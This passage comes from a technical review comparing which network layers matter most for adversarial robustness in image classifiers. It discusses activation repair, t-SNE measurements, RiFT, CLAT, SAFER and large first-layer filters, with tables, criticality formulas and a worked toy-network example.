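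They repaired one layer at a time in several networks. In a three-layer network for MNIST, repairing the first layer raised accuracy under PGD from 3.5% to 65.8%, while the other two layers gave 4.4% and 11.7%. The first layer was also best in two malware detectors. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the pattern was different:

| Repaired layer | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 7.2 |
| 0 (nearest the input) | 14.3 | 11.1 |
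| 1 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 45.3 | 60.7 |
| 4 | 58.2 | 46.2 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 7.6 |
| 6 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| All | 64.7 | 63.3 |

The best single layers here are in the middle, although Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that early layers have the most influence. Their other four attacks on this network give roughly the same result, with the best layer being 1, 2 or 3 and never 0. Their ranking for the combined repair starts with layers 4, 3 and 2.

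The accuracies need the same caution as those for the vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, the repairs apply only to inputs that a separate detector flags as adversarial. An attacker who knew this could try to evade the detector as well, and the main results include no such attack. Each figure also comes from repairs designed for the same attack used to test them. Repairs designed for PGD gave 63.3% accuracy under PGD but only 9.1% under one of the black-box attacks.

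### Where the damage is visible

Attacks usually shift the activations of deep layers the most. In the vision transformer, Islam and colleagues found that the activations for clean and attacked images were almost the same in the first three layers, drifted apart in the next six and diverged sharply in the last three. Yet their edits worked best in the first layer, so the layer that an attack disrupts most is not necessarily the best one to defend.

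Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024), in *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map. They counted a clean image and its attacked copy as overlapping if the clean image was closer to the copy than to its nearest neighbour from another class. In a wide ResNet with 28 layers, almost all pairs overlapped at first, and overlap dropped most sharply in the last of three groups of blocks. They write that differences emerge "early on", by which they mean before the final classifier, a range that includes layers other papers call deep.

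The maps are approximate. In the second network, the overlap fell sharply at one shallow convolution and then returned to almost 100%. Siddiqui and Breuel also used t-SNE but compared whole distributions of activations instead of pairs. They found clear differences after the first block of a ResNet-50 and almost no overlap after the fourth.

A successful attack always produces a large difference near the output, because the answer has to change. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) defines a vulnerability score for each layer from the size of the difference at that layer. The score measures how much of the perturbation has reached a layer, but not whether training that layer would remove it.

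The middle layers may keep more information than the output reflects. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) classified attacked images from the hidden features of an ordinary ResNet-18 and got 46.1% right, compared with 4.9% for the network's own output. Shallower features were not always more reliable, since stages 3 and 4 together did better (45.1%) than stages 2 and 3 (37.9%). An attack aimed at the output isn't designed to fool a classifier that uses the middle layers, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method would work against an attacker who knows which layers it uses.

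### The findings side by side

The table groups the findings on layers by what each experiment changed or measured.

| Experiment | Layers favoured | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| **Where noise enters** | | |
| Parametric Noise Injection | First five convolutions kept most noise | Learned strengths, no direct test |
| Adversarial Noise Propagation | First four layers | One-step attack |
| *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* | Convolutions; fully connected layers did worse | Only layers after the noise retrained |
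| Latent adversarial training, images | Deep, but not the last | Network already adversarially trained |
| Latent adversarial training, text classifier | Third layer | Score mixes clean and robust performance |
| Latent adversarial training, language models | Several layers at once | No published comparison by layer |
| Szegedy and colleagues; Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa | Deeper layers | Judged by clean accuracy |
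| Goodfellow and colleagues | Not the last hidden layer | Judged mainly by clean accuracy |
| Ukita and Ohki | A later hidden layer | Attacks small only in a hidden layer |
| **Which weights train** | | |
| Siddiqui and Breuel, CIFAR-10 | Shallow | Results only as graphs |
| Siddiqui and Breuel, ImageNet | Shallow and middle | One network, one-step training |
| **Where a penalty applies** | | |
| Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing | Last six convolutions | Shallow layers frozen, weak attack |
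| Xu and colleagues | Last block and fully connected layers | Much weaker under an adaptive attack |
| **Where activations change at test time** | | |
| Islam and colleagues | First layer | No adaptive attack |
| Ben Hmida and colleagues | First layer in small networks, middle in a ResNet-18 | Repairs tuned to each attack |
| Activation Amplification and Attenuation | Last block under PGD | No clear advantage under AutoAttack |
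| **Where capacity is added** | | |
| *Robust Experts* | Last stage | Whole network adversarially trained |
| **Which layer loses its trained weights** | | |
| Zhang, Bengio and Singer | Shallow in VGG, spread out in ResNets | Clean accuracy only |
| **Where damage is measured** | | |
| Islam and colleagues; Valentim and colleagues | Deep | Any successful attack changes the output |

### How much the different designs explain

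Noise teaches the layers after it to tolerate disturbance, whereas a penalty on a layer's activations trains that layer and the ones before it. In a 13-layer network, noise added after the third layer disturbs the input of the remaining ten, so all ten have to learn to tolerate it. Noise after the twelfth layer disturbs only the last one. The layers before the noise still receive a gradient, but their inputs are undisturbed. A penalty on the twelfth layer's activations trains the first twelve layers, and one on the third layer's activations trains only the first three.

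Shallow noise and deep penalties therefore both act on most of the network. This could explain why Adversarial Noise Propagation favours shallow layers and *IB-RAR* favours deep ones, even if no layer is more important than another. It can't be the whole explanation, because a penalty on the second fully connected layer reaches more weights than one on the first but gave only a third as much robustness.

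Training history may explain another disagreement. Latent adversarial training on images worked best at fairly deep layers, but it started from a network already trained on PGD examples in every layer. If the shallow layers had already learned most of what they could, the remaining gains would lie deeper. Repeating the search over layers on a network without prior adversarial training would test this.

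The damage measurements are compatible with the other findings if the best layer to defend need not be the most damaged one. A perturbation that grows with depth does the most damage in deep layers but is easier to stop near the input, which would favour shallow layers for both retraining and edits at test time.

The design differences explain less well why repairs to the ResNet-18 in *DeepProv* worked best in the middle layers. Activations in shallow layers may vary too much between clean images for a single typical value to replace them well. Ben Hmida and colleagues mention this difficulty for the ResNet in general, but don't compare it across layers.

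### The conflict that remains

Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing is harder to reconcile with the retraining experiments, because both control which weights are trained. Zhang and colleagues describe freezing the layers before conv8 in a VGG-16 and training only the rest. Siddiqui and Breuel divided their networks into modules at the pooling layers, one of which follows the seventh convolution in VGG-16. They therefore tested the same cut-off, in the same architecture and on the same dataset, and found that retraining only the later layers did not make the network robust. Yet Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing reportedly did slightly better under PGD than a network with all its layers trained on adversarial images.

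Siddiqui and Breuel retrained the deep layers from new random weights, while Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing fine-tunes the existing weights and adds a penalty. Starting from the existing weights and adding the penalty could both help training find better deep weights, but neither changes the frozen layers' output. If attacked images of cats and dogs overlap at the seventh convolution, fine-tuning can't separate them any more than retraining can.

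The difference in attacks is a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues used ten short PGD steps, while Siddiqui and Breuel used 200. The ten-step attack reduced an ordinary VGG-16 to 0% accuracy, so this explanation only works if the attack failed specifically on the stabilised network. That could happen if the penalty made the gradient less useful to an attacker.

For CIFAR-10, the retraining result is the better supported of the two. It held for four networks, in both directions, and under a much longer attack. To resolve the conflict, someone could freeze the first seven convolutions of an ordinary VGG-16, train the rest on PGD examples with and without the penalty, and run AutoAttack on both. If both networks fail, the two results no longer conflict. If only the one without the penalty fails, deep layers can provide robustness that ordinary adversarial training doesn't produce.

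## Training that treats layers differently

Adversarial Noise Propagation and Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing each apply one strength to all the layers they treat, and the 2019 papers on both methods call for a more adaptive approach. Later methods score each layer's criticality, an estimate of how much the network's robustness depends on that layer, and then train only some of the layers.

### Robust critical fine-tuning

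Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, started from adversarially trained networks and looked for a layer that they could retrain on clean images without losing robustness. Their method is known as RiFT. Its score, module robust criticality (MRC), is the largest rise in the loss on attacked images that a small change to one layer's weights can cause:

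$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\|\Delta\|_2\le\rho\|\theta_i\|_2}R(\theta_i+\Delta)-R(\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ denotes the weights of layer $i$, $R$ is the loss on attacked images with all other layers held fixed, and $\rho$ is 0.1. Computing the score exactly would require a new attack every time the weights change. To save time, Zhu and colleagues attack the images once with ten-step PGD, then take ten steps of gradient ascent on the layer's weights, shrinking the change whenever it exceeds the bound.

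They prove that fine-tuning a layer within the bound can't raise the loss by more than that layer's MRC. This follows from MRC being defined as a maximum. The proof doesn't cover what they do in practice, because the fixed attack can make the computed MRC too low and their fine-tuning doesn't bound the weights.

In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the worst small change to one convolution in stage 2 lowers robust accuracy by 2.9 points, while the worst change to one in the last stage lowers it by 53.0 points, from 53.6% to 0.6%. Some of this difference may come from layer size. If the weights were random, a change of 10% concentrated in one direction would be 0.6 times the layer's largest singular value in stage 1 and 1.7 times in the last stage, because the later matrices are larger.

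RiFT then has three steps:

1. Select the layer with the lowest MRC and freeze all the others.
2. Fine-tune the selected layer on clean images for ten epochs.
3. Blend the old and new weights, $(1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\theta_{\text{new}}$, and keep the blend with the best clean accuracy among those that lose at most 0.1 points of robust accuracy.

The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD at epsilon 8, before and after RiFT.

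| Network and dataset | Clean, before (%) | Clean, after (%) | PGD, before (%) | PGD, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.46 | 83.44 | 53.63 | 53.65 |
| Wide ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 87.41 | 87.89 | 55.40 | 55.41 |
| Wide ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 62.35 | 64.56 | 31.66 | 31.64 |
| Wide ResNet-34, Tiny ImageNet | 52.78 | 55.31 | 26.07 | 26.17 |

Step 3 requires robust accuracy to stay the same, so the result to judge is the gain in accuracy on clean images. Zhu and colleagues chose the weights by test accuracy, which probably inflates that gain slightly. When they started from ResNet-18 networks trained with TRADES or MART, the gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.3 or 0.4 points. They didn't test robustness with AutoAttack.

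The choice of layer made little difference to clean accuracy. On the ResNet-18, fine-tuning the most critical layer gave 83.4% on clean images, the same as the least critical one, but robust accuracy fell by 1.2 points to 52.5%. That loss is far smaller than the 53 points in the worst case, so MRC is a poor guide to what ordinary fine-tuning will do. The comparison also seems to favour RiFT, because the 52.5% result breaks the 0.1-point rule, and a blend close enough to the old weights would always satisfy that rule. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning the most critical layer could improve both clean and robust accuracy.

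### Criticality-leveraged adversarial training

Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality Leveraged Adversarial Training (CLAT) for Boosted Performance via Parameter Efficiency*, did the opposite: they trained the critical layers and froze the rest. The details here come from the conference version, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (2025). It first measures the "weakness" of each layer's output, which is how far an attack on the image can move it:

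$$W_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\,\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x)\|_2\Big],\qquad C_i=\frac{W_i}{W_{i-1}}$$

$N_i$ is the number of activations in layer $i$. The criticality $C_i$ is the factor by which layer $i$ increases the weakness it receives from the previous layer, and for the first layer $C_1 = W_1$. Finding the worst attack for every layer would be slow, so CLAT runs one PGD attack on the network's output and uses it for all the layers. It then computes every layer's score from two forward passes, one on the clean images and one on the attacked images. A batch of ten images is nearly always enough.

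The whole network first goes through PGD adversarial training, usually for 50 epochs. CLAT then selects roughly the top 5% of layers, which means one layer in a ResNet-18 and five in a DenseNet-121, and freezes the others. It trains the selected set $S$ for another 50 epochs on

$$L\big(F(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\sum_{i\in S}\|h_i(x+\delta)-h_i(x)\|_2$$

and selects the layers again every ten epochs. The first term uses clean images, and the attack in the second tries to move the hidden activations, whatever the label. This is close to the plain version of Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing, except that the layers come from a measurement and the network is already robust. That head start matters: CLAT on a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images reached just 34.5% robust accuracy.

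The table compares CLAT with PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at an epsilon of 0.03 (7.65/255).

| Network | Training | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 81.5 | 53.6 | 40.5 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD, then CLAT | 83.9 | 55.4 | 42.9 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 81.4 | 56.4 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD, then CLAT | 83.8 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| Wide ResNet-34 | PGD | 87.4 | 55.4 | 51.5 |
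| Wide ResNet-34 | PGD, then CLAT | 89.0 | 57.1 | 52.9 |

CLAT gained 1.4 to 3.2 points under AutoAttack and also improved clean accuracy. This is stronger evidence than there is for RiFT, which was tested only with gradient-based attacks. Gopal and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting, since ordinary adversarial training gets worse in its last epochs while CLAT keeps improving.

Their comparison with RiFT is less reliable. The figures for RiFT on CIFAR-10 match those of Zhu and colleagues to two decimal places and probably come from their paper, which used a slightly larger epsilon. For the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the table lists RiFT at 62.35% clean accuracy, just below CLAT's 62.38%. But Zhu and colleagues report 62.35% before applying RiFT and 64.56% afterwards. Another table repeats the VGG-19 results in a row labelled ResNet-18.

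The tests of layer selection also contain a puzzle. These are the results for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Layers that CLAT trains | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most critical | 83.8 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
| Least critical | 82.3 | 57.0 | 47.1 |
| Random | 79.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| None (PGD training only) | 81.4 | 56.4 | 46.2 |

Random layers did much worse than both the most and the least critical ones, though they should fall between the two. Gopal and colleagues don't explain why. They tuned the number of layers for the first two rows but don't say whether they did so for the third. The most critical layers' lead over the least critical, 2.4 points under AutoAttack, is therefore a better estimate of what the score contributes than their lead over random layers.

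### Two scores on one network

The two methods don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. A three-layer toy network can reverse the ranking completely. It has ReLUs after the first two layers and ends in a single score, which is positive for the correct class:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

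The input (1, 1) gives activations of (1, 1) and (2, 2) and a score of 4. An attacker who can move each input by 0.1 does best by lowering both, which gives activations of (0.9, 0.9) and (1.8, 1.8) and a score of 3.6. With the loss $\ln(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, the two criticality scores are as follows.

| Layer | Largest fall in score from a 10% weight change | MRC | CLAT criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
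| 1 | 1.14 | 0.055 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.018 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.011 | 2.83 |

Layer 1 is the most critical by MRC because its large weights almost cancel on this input, and a small change to them stops them cancelling. But it is the least critical for CLAT because it passes the attack on without enlarging it. Both methods would train layer 3 and freeze the other two, RiFT because layer 3 is the safest to retrain on clean images and CLAT because it most needs defence.

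Like a sensitivity penalty, CLAT's ranking depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling $W_2$ and halving $W_3$ leaves the network's output the same but changes the CLAT scores to 4.00 for layer 2 and 1.41 for layer 3, which reverses their order in the ranking. Zhu and colleagues prove that such rescaling does not change MRC.

Using a single attack for all the layers also affects the scores. Raising one input and lowering the other moves layer 1's output by (0.3, −0.3), three times as far as the attack on the score does. With the worst attack for each layer, as the formula requires, the original network's scores are 0.21, 2.00 and 0.94, and layer 2 comes first. Gopal and colleagues checked that PGD and AutoAttack select the same layers, but both attacks target the output, so this doesn't test whether a single attack can replace the worst attack for each layer.

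A third problem is that the formula divides by $N_i$. If every activation changes by the same amount, the Euclidean length of the change grows only with the square root of $N_i$, so layers with fewer activations get higher criticality. In a ResNet-18, the number of activations halves at the start of each later stage, which alone raises the criticality by 41% each time.

The scores also rank layers differently in a real network. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the most critical layer by MRC is in the last stage, while CLAT's top five all come earlier.

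### Whether the critical layers stay the same

Gopal and colleagues describe the critical layers as "near-identical" across datasets and take this as a sign that they depend on the architecture. Their ranked lists of the five most critical layers only partly support that claim.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 39, 14, 1, 3, 88 | 39, 15, 1, 2, 91 | 2 |
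| Wide ResNet-70 | 4, 17, 1, 59, 62 | 3, 17, 2, 59, 61 | 2 |
| ResNet-50 | 34, 41, 48, 3, 36 | 34, 43, 45, 6, 32 | 1 |
| Wide ResNet-34 | 26, 1, 30, 3, 28 | 26, 2, 30, 3, 27 | 3 |
| VGG-19 | 9, 11, 5, 3, 1 | 8, 13, 5, 3, 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-18 | 11, 10, 4, 2, 12 | 12, 9, 5, 2, 13 | 2 |

Only 13 of the 30 layers match exactly, though most of the others are within two positions of a match. Two shared layers is far more than chance would give in a network with 121 layers, but in one with 18, chance would give about 1.4 shared layers. CLAT trains just the top layer in the ResNet-18 and the VGG-19, and in both it chose a different layer for each dataset.

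The most critical layers are not at a common depth across architectures. On CIFAR-10, the most critical layer is the fourth of 70 in one network and the 26th of 34 in another, and most top-five lists mix shallow and deep layers. Layer 1 appears often, but even this is hard to interpret. The first convolution of a VGG-19 usually has 65,536 outputs, so if an attack changes each by 0.1, the printed formula gives the layer a criticality of 0.0004, too low to rank in the top five. Either the numbering starts at 0 or the code uses a different formula.

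The ranking also shifts during training. In the ResNet-50, CLAT selected layers 34, 41 and 48 at epoch 70, then 48, 3 and 36, then 36, 2 and 40, with no trend towards earlier or later layers. The ranking is bound to change somewhat, because the penalty lowers the scores of the layers it acts on. Keeping the first selection throughout training left the network slightly less robust than PGD training alone (46.1% against 46.2% under AutoAttack).

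Zhu and colleagues found both critical and non-critical layers in every network they examined, but their paper contradicts itself on how network size and task difficulty affect the balance. The main text says that smaller networks and networks trained on harder tasks have a larger share of non-critical layers. The appendix says these networks have less spare capacity, which would imply a smaller share.

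### Sharpness in vision transformers

*SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later method by members of the same group, scores each layer by the length of the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to that layer's weights. It treats layers with long gradients as prone to overfitting. The score resembles MRC, but it is based on a weight change of the same absolute size in every layer. In the toy network, it ranks layer 1 first, layer 3 second and layer 2 last, which differs from both earlier orderings.

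SAFER trains the sharpest layers, the kind that RiFT leaves unchanged. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and then updates the original weights with that gradient.

SAFER raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, from 48.1% to 68.5% under 20-step PGD, but only from 43.6% to 50.1% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. With randomly chosen layers, accuracy was 65.5% under PGD and 45.4% under AutoAttack, so most of the PGD gain does not depend on which layers the method selects. Choosing the sharpest layers instead of random ones added about 4.7 points under AutoAttack.

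RiFT and CLAT both made this transformer less robust, with accuracies of 44.3% and 46.3% under PGD. Gopal and colleagues attribute this to its mix of layer types, whose outputs aren't directly comparable. SAFER consistently selected the same five layers on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at the smallest batch size they tried.

### A robust first layer

Another option is to build the difference between layers into the architecture. Adversarial training already seems to give the first layer a special role. Mądry and colleagues found that the first convolution of their robust networks was left with only three active filters, which apply a threshold. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022) also reports early thresholding filters that can remove perturbations. If a black pixel has a value of 0 and an attacker can raise it to 0.3, a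 filter that subtracts 0.3 and then applies a ReLU outputs zero in both cases.

In *First line of defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024) tried to get a similar effect without adversarial training. In a ResNet-20, they enlarged the filters of the first convolution from 3×3 to 15×15 pixels, increased their number from 16 to 256, and added max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 5×5 window. Large filters can average out fine noise. Averaging over 225 pixels shrinks changes of random sign to about a fifteenth of their size, but it doesn't shrink changes that all have the same sign.

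Strong attacks have tested the design, and it fails at the usual epsilon. The main results use an epsilon of 1/255, where accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.4% to 55.1%. An appendix gives larger values:

| Epsilon | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps (%) | 60.2 | 36.8 | 11.0 | 0.9 |
| AutoAttack (%) | 55.2 | 27.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The network's clean accuracy is 83.3%. The adversarially trained ResNet-20 from He and colleagues had almost the same clean accuracy, 83.8%, and 39.1% accuracy under seven-step PGD at 8/255. Suresh and colleagues claim to outperform adversarial training, but on CIFAR-10 they compare against a network trained on one-step attacks at 8/255 and tested at 1/255. That network had only 70.3% clean accuracy.

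The new layer also requires changes deeper in the network. The first residual block must take 256 channels instead of 16, and the design removes all later max-pooling from VGG-16. Suresh and colleagues concede that the layer doesn't provide robustness by itself on ImageNet, where they combined it with adversarial training.

### Adaptive coefficients since 2019

CLAT comes closest to the separate penalty coefficients that Zhang and colleagues wanted for Sensitive Neuron Stabilizing. It measures layers to choose which ones to penalize and updates the choice during training, but every selected layer gets the same $\lambda$ and every other layer gets zero. Its penalty also isn't divided by $N_i$, so a layer's size affects how much it contributes. SAFER makes the same kind of on-or-off choice, and RiFT selects a single layer once.

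*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also concentrates the defence at a chosen layer, in this case in a language model. Its method trains at most 0.02% of the parameters and needs about 30% less computation per step than latent adversarial training, but the resulting model is less robust.

Parametric Noise Injection already learned a noise strength for each layer in 2019, but only for random noise. Kumari and colleagues came closer to the adaptive adversarial noise that Liu and colleagues wanted, although they measured each layer's bound instead of learning it.

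Learning a penalty coefficient by gradient descent has the same problem that made the noise vanish in Parametric Noise Injection. If the loss contains $\lambda_l P_l$, where $P_l$ is the penalty on layer $l$, its derivative with respect to $\lambda_l$ is $P_l$, which is never negative, so training shrinks every coefficient to zero. Fixing the sum of the coefficients doesn't help, because training then shifts the whole sum to the layer with the smallest penalty. The coefficients need a separate objective, such as accuracy on attacked images held out from training. Setting each one in proportion to a criticality score would take less computation, but with CLAT's score the result would depend on how the network happens to scale its activations.
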